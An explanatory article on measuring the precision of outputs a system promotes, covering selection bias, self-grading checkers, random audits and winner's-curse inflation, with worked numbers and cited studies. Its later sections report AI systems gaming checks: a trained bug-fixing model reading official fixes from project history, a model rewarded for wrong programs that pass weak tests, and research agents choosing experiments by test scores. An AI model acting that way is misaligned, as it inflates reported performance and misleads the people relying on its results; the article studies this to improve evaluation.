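# Measuring precision on the outputs a system promotes, and checking it with independent random audits

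## Decide which precision is wanted

Precision is the share of a system's selected outputs that are right. It is a common measure for search engines, spam filters, programs that look for faults in software and, increasingly, AI systems that produce more findings than anyone has time to read. Its companion is recall, the share of all the right items that the system managed to select. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, part of a textbook on search systems, gives both as ratios of counts. Call a selected item that is right a true positive (tp), a selected item that is wrong a false positive (fp), and a right item that the system passed over a false negative (fn). Then:

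precision = tp / (tp + fp)

recall = tp / (tp + fn)

Neither formula counts the wrong items that the system correctly left out, because counting them can make a useless system look accurate. In most searches, over 99.9% of the documents are irrelevant, so a search engine that returned nothing would be right about nearly every document.

BkCheck, a bug-finding tool used at the Chinese technology company Tencent, is a simple example. It analyzes programs without running them and raises an alarm wherever the code looks faulty, for instance where it might divide by zero. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) collects 433 of its past alarms, of which 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms, giving a precision of 24%. These alarms cannot be used to measure the tool's recall, because they don't include the bugs it missed.

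The same study passed the tool's reports through filters built on language models. One of them, LLMPFA, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping recall high. If it had kept all 105 real bugs, 7 to 20 false alarms would have remained, and precision would have risen from 24% to between 84% and 94%. Developers would then have little more than a quarter as many reports to read, but BkCheck itself would not have found any more bugs.

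The candidate pool is every output the system produced in the period or task under study. Promoted items are the subset that the system put forward, for example on the basis of its own score, check or ranking. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) used similar terms in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, which describes NELL, a program that read web pages and proposed candidate facts, such as which city lies in which state. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one source supported it with a confidence above 0.9, or if several sources proposed it with lower confidence.

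An audit also needs reference labels, the judgements it treats as correct, which people make independently of the system. People can rarely label everything, so they label an audit sample, a set of items drawn at random with known probabilities. Because the probabilities are known, a few hundred labels can represent many thousands of items.

### Three figures under one name

People use the word "precision" for at least three different quantities.

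- Self-reported precision (A) is the share of promoted items that the system's own labels or checks call right.
- Audited promoted precision (B) is the share of promoted items that are right, which auditors estimate from human labels on a random sample of those items.
- Pool precision (C) is the share of the whole candidate pool that is right, which auditors estimate from human labels on a random sample of the pool.

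NELL's published figures are audited promoted precision. Carlson and colleagues divided its 67-day run into three periods and had people judge 100 randomly chosen promoted beliefs from each. Estimated precision fell from 90% to 71% to 57%, although NELL promoted a similar number of beliefs in each period (between 76,000 and 89,000). The promotion counts therefore didn't show the decline, and detecting it took human labels. Because the judges saw only promoted beliefs, the figures don't measure the quality of the candidates that NELL held back.

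A hypothetical example shows how much the three quantities can differ. A system produces 10,000 candidates and promotes the 1,000 with the highest confidence. The rest fall into a middle group and a low group.

| Group, by the system's confidence | Candidates | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (promoted) | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 2,100 | 70% |
| Low | 6,000 | 2,400 | 40% |
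| Whole pool | 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% |

The system's own checker passes 970 of the 1,000 promoted items. Self-reported precision is therefore 97%, audited promoted precision 90% and pool precision 54%. Promotion finds 900 of the 5,400 right items, a recall of 16.7%. (These are the true values. A real auditor would have only estimates of the last three.)

The distance from the self-reported figure to the pool figure splits into two parts:

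A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

43 points = 7 points + 36 points

The first part is labelling error, since A and B describe the same 1,000 items and differ only in the judge. The second part is selection, since B and C rest on the same kind of human judgement but cover different sets of items. Keeping the parts separate helps because they call for different responses. A perfect checker would close the 7-point gap but leave the 36-point gap unchanged. The 36-point gap arises because the system's confidence does sort right items from wrong ones, and half of the 9,000 candidates it held back are wrong, so the gap is not in itself a fault.

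The 7-point gap is a net figure, and it can make the checker look better than it is. Of the 1,000 promoted items, 100 are wrong. If the checker passes all 900 right items, it must also pass 70 wrong ones to reach 970. If it rejects 30 right items, it must pass all 100 wrong ones. So it passes between 70% and 100% of the wrong items.

Either part can also be negative. A is below B when the checker is stricter than the human judges, and B is below C when the confidence score ranks items worse than chance. The two parts can cancel, so the checker may be unsound even if the self-reported figure matches the pool precision.

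One measurement of how large the labelling part is in practice comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities on their own. After the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two AI repair programs the competition's vulnerabilities and automatically checked whether the software still built with each patch, whether the input that had exposed the bug still triggered it, and whether the functional tests passed. Two experts then reviewed the patches by hand. Among the patches that had passed every automatic check, they found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simpler program called MultiRetrieval. These patches therefore score 62% and 54% by the experts' judgement, compared with 100% by the automatic checks. Some patches had suppressed the crash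 without fixing its cause, an error that a test for the crash will miss.

Measuring the selection part takes labels on items that the system did not promote. The 2025 study *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* collected some when it sorted a large body of software issue reports by whether they concerned large language models. It checked 10% of the group to be kept and found a precision of 92.9%. It then checked 5% of the group to be discarded, found a false negative rate of 1.2%, and excluded the remainder on that basis. The 92.9% alone could not have justified the exclusion. In the invented system, the same check would find that 50% of the unpromoted candidates were right, and discarding them all would lose 4,500 right items.

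### Who needs which figure

Audited promoted precision is a legitimate figure for someone who uses only the promoted items. A developer who receives the 1,000 reports and never sees the other 9,000 can expect nine in ten to be worth the time, whatever the low group contains. Stanford NLP makes the same point about web search, where people want every result on the first page to be relevant and have no interest in the rest. Paralegals and intelligence analysts, by contrast, want as many of the relevant documents as they can get and will accept fairly low precision to get them, so they need recall as well.

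Pool precision is the right figure for questions about more than the promoted set, such as whether the other 9,000 candidates are worth reading or how good the system is at generating candidates. Self-reported precision is at best a convenient substitute for B, and without human labels no one knows how good a substitute it is.

Quoting B for the whole output is a mistake, because 90% of the pool would be 9,000 right items and there are only 5,400. The mistake is easy to make when a large count appears next to a high rate. For example, the AI company Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, along with a true positive rate of 94.2%, which it defines over the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed.

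### Promoting fewer items raises precision

B can rise even when the system has not improved. Suppose the invented system's developers tighten its threshold so that it promotes only its 100 most confident candidates, and 99 of them are right. Audited promoted precision rises from 90% to 99%, but the system still produces the same 10,000 candidates and ranks them in the same order. Recall drops from 16.7% to 1.8%, and users get 801 fewer right items.

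| Items promoted | Right | Audited promoted precision | Recall | Pool precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99% | 1.8% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 16.7% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% | 55.6% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% | 100% | 54% |

As a system promotes more outputs from the same ranking, recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls if higher-confidence outputs are more often correct. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, B's precision would stay near 54% at every threshold.

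Machine learning researchers study this trade-off as selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes it with a predictor f and a selector g, where the system answers input x if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. Coverage is the probability of answering, P(g(x) = 1). Selective risk is the expected loss on the inputs the system answers, E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is one minus the true precision of the promoted items. The selector is usually a cut-off on an uncertainty score, and moving the cut-off trades risk against coverage.

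*SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a system's full performance by its risk-coverage curve, which plots risk at each level of coverage. The invented system's curve runs through a risk of 1% at 1% coverage, 10% at 10%, 25% at 40% and 46% at full coverage. Cutting promotions from 1,000 to 100 moves the system along this curve, whereas a better system would have a lower curve. Comparing two versions fairly therefore requires equal coverage, and *SelectiveNet* defines the best selective model as the one with the least risk at a given coverage, or the most coverage at a given risk. Readers can't make this comparison if a report of higher precision omits the number of promoted items.

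Some tests of language models already report both measures. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, an implementation of a test made of short factual questions, reports the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. A model that declines hard questions can do well on the second measure, but the declined questions still count in the total for the first.

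In the AI Cyber Challenge final, Shellphish had 11 counted patches, all correct. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 37, of which 31 (83.8%) were correct. Team Atlanta earned 171.0 points for patching and Shellphish earned 54.3. Zhang and colleagues think Shellphish's perfect score likely reflects strict filtering before submission and the particular challenges it patched, rather than a solution to the problem of wrong patches. The points gap is weak evidence about filtering, though, because Shellphish also had configuration faults during the final. Submitting many patches could also hurt a team. Theori had 63 counted patches, of which only 31.7% were correct, and it lost second place because of its accuracy penalty.

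A system can abstain on an item without discarding it. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, a prediction that fails the threshold can be kept as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to handle. If someone actually reviews those candidates, a strict threshold loses much less than the recall column suggests.

How strict to be depends on how much harm a wrong item does. *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations* tested a program on 374 analogy questions of the kind found in the SAT, the US college entrance exam, and notes that skipping hard questions increases precision and decreases recall. At the time, the SAT gave one point for a right answer and none for a skipped one, and deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong one. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right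 exceeds 20%. The invented system should then promote everything, which would score 4,250 points, compared with 875 for promoting only its top 1,000 items. If a wrong item lost three points instead, promoting the top 1,000 would be the best of the four choices in the table, with 600 points, compared with 96 for the top 100. Cutting from 1,000 items to 100 is worthwhile only once a wrong item does about eight times as much harm as a right item does good.

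## Work out how selection has moved the figure

In the invented system, 90% of the promoted items are right, but only 54% of the pool is, so labelling only promoted items overstates pool precision by 36 points. A short formula gives this gap for any rule that decides which items get a label. Let Z = 1 if an item is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let S = 1 if someone selected and labelled the item, and 0 if not. Pool precision is E[Z], the average of Z over every item, and precision among the labelled items is E[Z | S=1].

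The product SZ equals 1 only for items that are both labelled and right, so its average over the pool is:

E[SZ] = P(S=1) × E[Z | S=1]

If labelling had nothing to do with correctness, E[SZ] would equal P(S=1) × E[Z]. The covariance of S and Z is the difference between the two:

Cov(S, Z) = E[SZ] − P(S=1) × E[Z]

Substituting the first line into the second and dividing by P(S=1) gives the bias:

E[Z | S=1] − E[Z] = Cov(S, Z) / P(S=1)

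In the example, 900 of the 10,000 items are both labelled and right, so E[SZ] = 0.09. One item in ten has a label, so P(S=1) × E[Z] = 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054. The covariance is the difference, 0.036. Dividing it by P(S=1) gives 0.036 / 0.1 = 0.36, the gap between 90% and 54%.

The formula also works for a smaller population, such as the promoted items alone. Suppose 90% of 1,000 promoted items are right, but reviewers label only the 100 with the highest confidence and find 99 right. The covariance within the promoted set is 0.099 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the bias is 0.009 / 0.1 = 0.09. The reviewers would report an audited promoted precision of 99% instead of 90%. Human labels don't prevent this, because the error comes from the choice of items.

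### The direction depends on the selection rule

Reviewing high-confidence items raises the figure, and reviewing low-confidence ones lowers it. The table applies different selection rules to the same pool. In the complaints row, users have complained about 400 items, 40 of which are right.

| Items reviewed | Number | Share right | Cov(S, Z) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group | 1,000 | 90% | 0.036 | +36 points |
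| Low group | 6,000 | 40% | −0.084 | −14 points |
| Items with a complaint | 400 | 10% | −0.0176 | −44 points |
| Random draw | 1,000 | about 54% | about 0 | about 0 |

The low group's covariance is the largest in magnitude, but its bias is fairly small because the rule selects 60% of the pool, which keeps the average of the selected items fairly close to the pool's average. A rule that selects few items can produce a much larger gap. Selection by complaint is a realistic example. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, note that the conversations human graders see from a deployed AI system have often reached them through a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention.

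Knowing the selection rule is not always enough to tell whether selection has raised or lowered the figure. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that want to choose the best of several chatbots or support procedures. A language model scores every case from 0 to 1, and human experts audit some of the cases. In one constructed example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the experts audit every case that scores above 0.5 and a small fraction q of the rest.

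Suppose first that the experts' verdict always equals the score. The true average is 0.5, but the audited cases come mostly from the upper half, where the average is 0.75. The audited average is therefore too high by 0.25 × (1 − q) / (1 + q), which is 0.245 if q is 1% and approaches 0.25 as q shrinks. Now suppose the verdict is always one minus the score, so the language model's scores rank the cases in reverse. The true average and the audit rule are unchanged, but the bias is now close to −0.25.

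Such a bias can also lead a company to choose the worse option. Ao and colleagues give an example of two options with true averages of 0.5 and 0.625. As q shrinks, their audited averages approach 0.75 and 0.25 respectively, so a company that compared audited averages would pick the worse option, however many audits it ran.

### More labels do not remove the bias

If reviewers label twice as many items but choose them in the same way, each item's chance of getting a label doubles. Cov(S, Z) and P(S=1) both double, so their ratio, which is the bias, stays the same. The bias disappears only as reviewers approach labelling the whole pool, when they can no longer favour one kind of item over another.

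Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this on PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 language model responses that users rated from 1 to 100 for satisfaction. They divided the responses into 63 domains, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. Users also chose which response to continue from, and they rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Their simulation sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction in each domain as if the sample were random. The samples therefore had too few highly rated responses, which lowers the estimates.

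They repeated the exercise 100 times at increasing labeling budgets, and the bias persisted. The 95% confidence intervals, which should cover the true average in 95% of repeated samples, did so much less often. Kawano and colleagues cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's point that, with this problem, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

The link between selection and satisfaction in this simulation was very weak. With 5% of the responses labelled, about 3,400 of them, the correlation between having a label and the rating was only about 0.029 in size. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation r shows why that was enough to matter. With p = P(S=1) and σ the standard deviation of Z:

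bias = r × √((1 − p) / p) × σ

At p = 0.05 the square root is about 4.4, so a correlation of 0.029 shifts the average by about 0.13 standard deviations. A random sample of 60 ratings has a typical error of that size, so 3,400 labels with this correlation estimate overall satisfaction about as accurately as 60 random ones. The same correlation would move a precision of 54% by about 6 points.

A larger sample makes the error harder to notice, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. If 54% of the items in a very large pool are right, and reviewers are about 18% more likely to pick a right item than a wrong one, about 58% of the items they read will be right, however many they read.

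| Labels | Typical 95% interval | How often it covers 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% ± 9.7 points | 87% |
| 400 | 58% ± 4.8 points | 63% |
| 1,600 | 58% ± 2.4 points | 10% |

### The same error in medicine, lending and search

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A definitive test may be invasive or expensive, so doctors tend to order it for patients who tested positive on a cheaper one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites Begg and Greenes (1983) as showing that this can bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

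Labeling promoted items more heavily than others can leave precision accurate but badly distort recall and specificity. In the invented system, suppose reviewers label all 1,000 promoted items and a random 90 of the 9,000 others, of which 45 turn out right. Precision among the promoted items is still 90%, because all of them were labeled. But recall calculated from the labeled items alone appears to be 95% (900 of 945) when it is really 16.7% (900 of 5,400). Specificity, the share of wrong items that the system left out, appears to be 31% (45 of 145) when it is really 98% (4,500 of 4,600).

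Machine learning researchers usually call this the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized in 2017, according to Schubert and colleagues. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives lending, hiring and health care as examples. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring them. The labels are missing because of earlier decisions that perhaps nobody thought of as drawing a sample.

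Search researchers face a different version of this problem because they fill in the missing labels. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Li and Kanoulas, 2017) explains that organizers of a search evaluation usually take the top-ranked documents from every participating system, have people judge that combined set, and count all other documents as irrelevant. A new system then gets no credit for relevant documents it finds outside the set, which is called pooling bias. In the invented system, the true pool precision is 54%, but counting the 9,000 unlabelled items as wrong would put it at 9%, and leaving them out puts it at 90%.

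Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured how much pooling bias affects comparisons between systems. They ran 11 search systems on four test collections, with a language model judging relevance. Then, for each of six model families in turn, they treated as irrelevant the documents that only that family had found. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems, ten of them on the biomedical collection TREC-COVID and none on Natural Questions, where different families found more of the same documents. Judging the missing documents necessarily corrected all 19 reversals, because the complete judgements defined the correct order. The experiment can't detect errors in the language model's own judgements.

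Li and Kanoulas avoid pooling bias by choosing documents at random with known probabilities. They sample more heavily from the systems that seem to perform best, and correct for the uneven sampling when they compute the results. People can then use the same judgements to evaluate a later system without systematically penalising it.

### Which measures move

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates five ways labels can go missing. It uses 10,000 generated examples and a model whose prediction for each one is the exact probability of a positive label. The table compares the model's true performance with the performance measured from the labelled examples alone. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A model is calibrated if its predicted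 probabilities match how often the event happens.

| Examples that get a label | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (true performance) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Looks correct |
| Mostly hard ones | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Looks correct |
| Mostly easy ones | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Looks correct |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Risk looks overstated |
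| All positives, half the negatives | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Risk looks understated |

Precision changed under every rule except the random one. Recall stayed the same when selection depended only on the label, because dropping half the positives at random leaves the same proportion of them above the model's threshold. Precision is calculated from both positives and negatives, so it changes when one becomes scarcer relative to the other. In the last row, 75 of every 100 examples the model flags are positive. Removing half of the 25 negatives leaves 75 positives out of 87.5, a precision of 0.86.

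Calibration survived when selection depended only on how hard an example was for the model, because the choice of which examples to label was then effectively random among those with the same predicted probability. Reviewers can use the same reasoning to correct a biased review. If they chose items only by the system's confidence, the share right within each confidence group is still sound, and they can weight each group's figure by the group's proportion of the pool. For the invented system, this gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 54%.

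### When reweighting works, and when it fails

This repair is a form of inverse probability weighting, which weights each labelled item by one divided by its chance of getting a label. An item with a 1% chance counts as 100 items. In the construction by Ao and colleagues, weighting the audited cases this way brings the average back to 0.5 whether the language model's scores are right or backwards.

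Weighting also recovered the true values under all five of the rules that Corbin and colleagues simulated, but they had written the rules and so knew each item's exact chance of being labelled. Someone analysing past reviews has to estimate those chances, and errors in the estimates carry over into the result. Ulichney and Coston set out two conditions for such a correction. Every kind of item must have had some chance of being labelled, which an analyst can partly check from the data. Among items with the same recorded features, the choice of which to label must also have been unrelated to the outcome, which an analyst can't test directly.

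If some items had no chance of review, weighting the reviewed items cannot correct for leaving them out. If reviewers label only the top 1,000 items in a pool of 10,000 and find that 900 are right, precision over the whole pool could be anywhere from 9%, if the other 9,000 are all wrong, to 99%, if they are all right. Narrowing that range requires either labels from the rest of the pool or an assumption about it.

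A very small chance of review is only a little better than none. If each of the 6,000 items in the low group has a 0.1% chance of review, reviewers will see about six of them, and each will stand for 1,000 items. One label then moves the estimate of pool precision by 10 percentage points. The estimate is right on average over repeated samples, but any one estimate can be far off.

Corbin and colleagues studied a case where using a model removes the labels needed to check it. They trained models to predict the results of three common hospital laboratory tests, so that an alert could advise doctors against ordering a test with a predictable result. If doctors follow the alerts, the hospital never sees results for the cases in which the model was most confident. In simulations on past patient data, the AUROC measured on the remaining cases was up to 20% lower than the true AUROC, which could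 lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool. They propose withholding some alerts at random and giving those cases more weight. If the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, for example, each of those cases counts 20 times. The weighted estimate matched the true AUROC on average, but it became less precise as the share of withheld alerts approached zero.

Selection on unrecorded facts is harder to deal with because the data may show no sign of it. Suppose reviewers label all of the invented system's top and middle groups and 600 items from the low group. According to the records, one low-group item in ten got a label, so an analyst gives each a weight of 10. But the reviewers had skipped items that looked implausible at a glance, and 420 of the 600 they kept are right. The analyst therefore estimates that the low group contains 4,200 right items, when it actually contains 2,400, and puts pool precision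 at 72%, which is 18 points too high.

The heart study by Schubert and colleagues shows how badly selection can mislead. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter, an invasive test. Doctors order that test partly because of symptoms and blood results that don't appear on the ECG. A patient who gets the test despite a normal-looking ECG probably gave doctors another reason for concern, so among tested patients a normal ECG can look like a sign of disease. The models scored an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones, which is worse than guessing.

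The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. For tested patients the outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow, and for untested patients it was a major cardiac event within 30 days, which is an imperfect sign of missed disease. Random errors in that outcome would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but would not by themselves push it below that. Among untested patients, the model trained on unstable angina, which may not show on the ECG, scored lowest, at 0.310, while models trained on conditions that do show on it scored 0.680 to 0.709. Weights based on the ECG alone could not have corrected for the doctors' other reasons for testing.

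## Check whether the system graded itself

A precision figure can also be wrong even if it covers every promoted item. This can happen when the same checker decides which items to promote and which count as right, or when someone tests several versions of a system and reports the best one's score.

### When the checker that promotes also scores

Suppose a coding system releases every program that passes its automatic tests, and counts a program as right if it passed. Self-reported precision is then 100%, whatever the programs are like. Three quantities determine how many of the released programs really are right:

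- θ is the share of all outputs that are right (the pool precision).
- s is the share of right outputs that pass the checker.
- α is the share of wrong outputs that pass the checker.

A randomly chosen output is both right and promoted with probability sθ, and both wrong and promoted with probability α(1 − θ). The promoted items consist of these two groups, so the share of them that are right is:

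promoted precision = sθ / (sθ + α(1 − θ))

Suppose 5% of outputs are right (θ = 0.05), and the checker passes 95% of the right outputs (s = 0.95) and 10% of the wrong ones (α = 0.10). Of 10,000 outputs, 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong, so the checker passes 475 right outputs and 950 wrong ones. Only a third of the 1,425 outputs that pass and are promoted are right.

A checker with these error rates would be reliable for a system that is usually right. The table applies the same checker to different pools.

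| Share of all outputs that are right | Promoted precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 70.4% |
| 5% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 8.8% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the number of right outputs per wrong one. The checker multiplies the odds by s/α, which is 9.5 here, so odds of 1 to 19 in the pool become 1 to 2 among the promoted outputs. To reach 90% precision from a pool that is 5% right, the checker could pass only about 1 in 180 of the wrong outputs. A checker that worked well on easy problems may therefore do badly on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

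Running the same checker twice doesn't necessarily help. As Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a set of tests that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. If the checker's errors were instead independent on each run, requiring two passes would cut α to 0.01 and raise precision in the example to 83%.

Retrying has a similar limit. Suppose a system attempts a problem until an attempt passes, and each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right and a 14% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the system will have a passing answer to about 95% of such problems, but only a third of those answers will be right, however many attempts it makes. Zhang cites Stroebl and colleagues (2024) for this limit.

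### Optimising against the checker

The value of α depends on both the checker and which wrong outputs the system produces, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the checker. When a system isn't optimised to pass, a wrong output passes only if the checks happen to miss its error. Training the system to pass, or letting it revise its work until it passes, favours any output that passes, whether or not it is correct. Wrong outputs that the checks miss can then become more common.

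If training raised α from 0.10 to 0.30 in the example and changed nothing else, the checker would pass 3,325 outputs instead of 1,425. The number of right ones would still be 475, so precision would drop from 33% to 14%, even though the higher pass count would look like progress. If training also doubled the share of right outputs to 10%, precision would still fall, to 26%. Optimisation lowers precision when it raises α by a larger factor than it raises the odds of an output being right.

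Zhang tested this on a small language model. In one set of runs, the model trained on 250 short programming tasks and earned a reward for each program that passed the task's roughly three original tests. Other runs used the same model and tasks but a different set of about 105 tests per task. Under the original tests, the model earned rewards for 2,821 programs that failed the larger set.

Zhang audited all 2,821 and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The others included correct programs that the larger set had rejected by mistake, and failures due to invalid inputs or time limits. The larger set therefore could not replace reference labels, since the audit confirmed only about half of its rejections in this group as wrong programs. The audit also missed any wrong programs that passed both sets.

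The 95% interval for the share truly wrong is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in particular tasks. Zhang treats the result as exploratory. The share started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang added rules for excusing a failure, and the interval doesn't cover uncertainty about those rules. In the same audit of two other models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

This experiment did not show the problem growing with training. Programs that failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat for a second model and fell for the third. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong answer.

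The training method helps explain why. It samples eight programs for each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training favours neither. All the reinforcement goes to wrong programs only if every passing program in the group is wrong. When checked against the larger set, that was true of 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

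The weak tests still inflated the score. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the larger set, but the two groups of runs ended within 0.20 points of each other on new tasks. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and cites other studies in which exploitation grew during training. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation doesn't always raise α, but weak evidence about larger models or longer training.

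Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

A system can also raise its score by looking up the answers. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that designs training runs for other models, including one that fixes software bugs. One version of the bug-fixing model passed the hidden tests in 48.80% of its runs on 77 held-out tasks. The agent then inspected the model's behaviour and found that the model was using commands that display a project's history, where it could read the official fixes. After the developers removed access to the history, the score was 31.04%, barely above the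 model's 30.19% before training.

The tests may have labelled the copied fixes correctly, since an official fix should work. But it would have been a mistake to treat 48.80% as the success rate on faults whose fixes the model can't look up. An automatic process that promoted the highest-scoring version would have kept this one, because the best legitimate version reached only 38.16%. The developers trained each version only once, but the evidence for a leak doesn't depend on the drop in score, because the logs showed how the model was getting the answers.

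### The best of many versions

Reporting the best of several scores can inflate precision even if every label is correct. Suppose developers build 20 variants of a system, each of which is right 70% of the time. They have people label a separate random sample of 100 outputs from each variant, and report the highest score. That score will probably be above 70%, because some samples will contain more correct outputs than usual by chance.

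Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the standard formula for independent, normally distributed scores. If J variants have the same true average μ, and each score has a typical error of σ, then:

expected highest score = μ + σ × c(J)

Here c(J) is the expected highest of J independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and c(20) is about 1.87. A score based on 100 items has a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.58 points. The expected highest score is therefore 70 + 1.87 × 4.58, or about 79%. (The normal curve is an approximation, and the exact calculation gives 78.3%.)

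| Variants tested | 100 items each | 400 items each | 1,600 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 72.7% | 71.3% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 75.7% | 72.9% |

This is the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) called it the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of each option and choose the highest. The estimate for the chosen option can be too high on average even when each estimate is right on average. Unlike the bias from labelling only certain kinds of item, this error shrinks as the number of labels grows.

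The calculation assumes that each variant is scored on its own 100 items, so that the variants' errors are independent. If all 20 variants were scored on the same 100 items, an easy set would raise all their scores together, and luck would have less effect on which variant won. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the expected excess would be half as large, about 4.3 points. The excess would also be small if one variant were far better than the others, because it would win even without luck.

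Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, retested finalists in this way. Metoyer searched for reward functions that would help a learning program solve small grid puzzles. Two search methods each tried 120 candidates, and each candidate's score averaged three training runs on each of two tasks. CMA-ES concentrated on areas where earlier candidates had scored well, while random search drew candidates without using earlier scores. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method with ten new random seeds per task.

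| Search method | Score in the search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

In the search, all three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three from random search, but on new seeds the order reversed. The drop in the CMA-ES scores fits a winner's curse, which wouldn't explain why the random-search scores rose. Metoyer calls the winner's-curse explanation post hoc and notes that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty. Differences between processors also added noise.

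Metoyer used the retest to pick one winner per method, so each winner's retest score was again the best of three. In a final test with 20 more seeds per task, the CMA-ES winner's score barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.593, while the random-search winner's score fell from 0.632 to 0.581.

### Systems that choose their own results

Automated research can produce a winner's curse without anyone deciding to report the best score. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. Both systems score their own experiments to decide which to develop or report. Good practice is to base that choice on training and validation results and to use the test data only once, at the end.

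Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged, so the worst experiment now had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments as before. Each row below covers 200 trials per condition.

| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
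|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

Both systems clearly used test scores to choose experiments, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them much more heavily. The study doesn't measure how much this inflates results in a typical paper, where the best experiment on validation data is usually also the best on test data. A careful human might also hesitate over an experiment with excellent validation results and terrible test results. The study covers only two systems and one artificial classification task.

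Readers would struggle to detect this selection from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it in a set of projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, little better than guessing, and 70% when also given the logs and code.

### Correcting the best score

The simplest correction is to test the winner on fresh data. In the example with 20 variants, the developers have already collected 2,000 labels, and another 100 for the winning variant would give a score that averages 70%. They should expect the score to drop by about 9 points even though nothing has gone wrong. If they then use the new labels to choose again, they will need more fresh data to test that choice.

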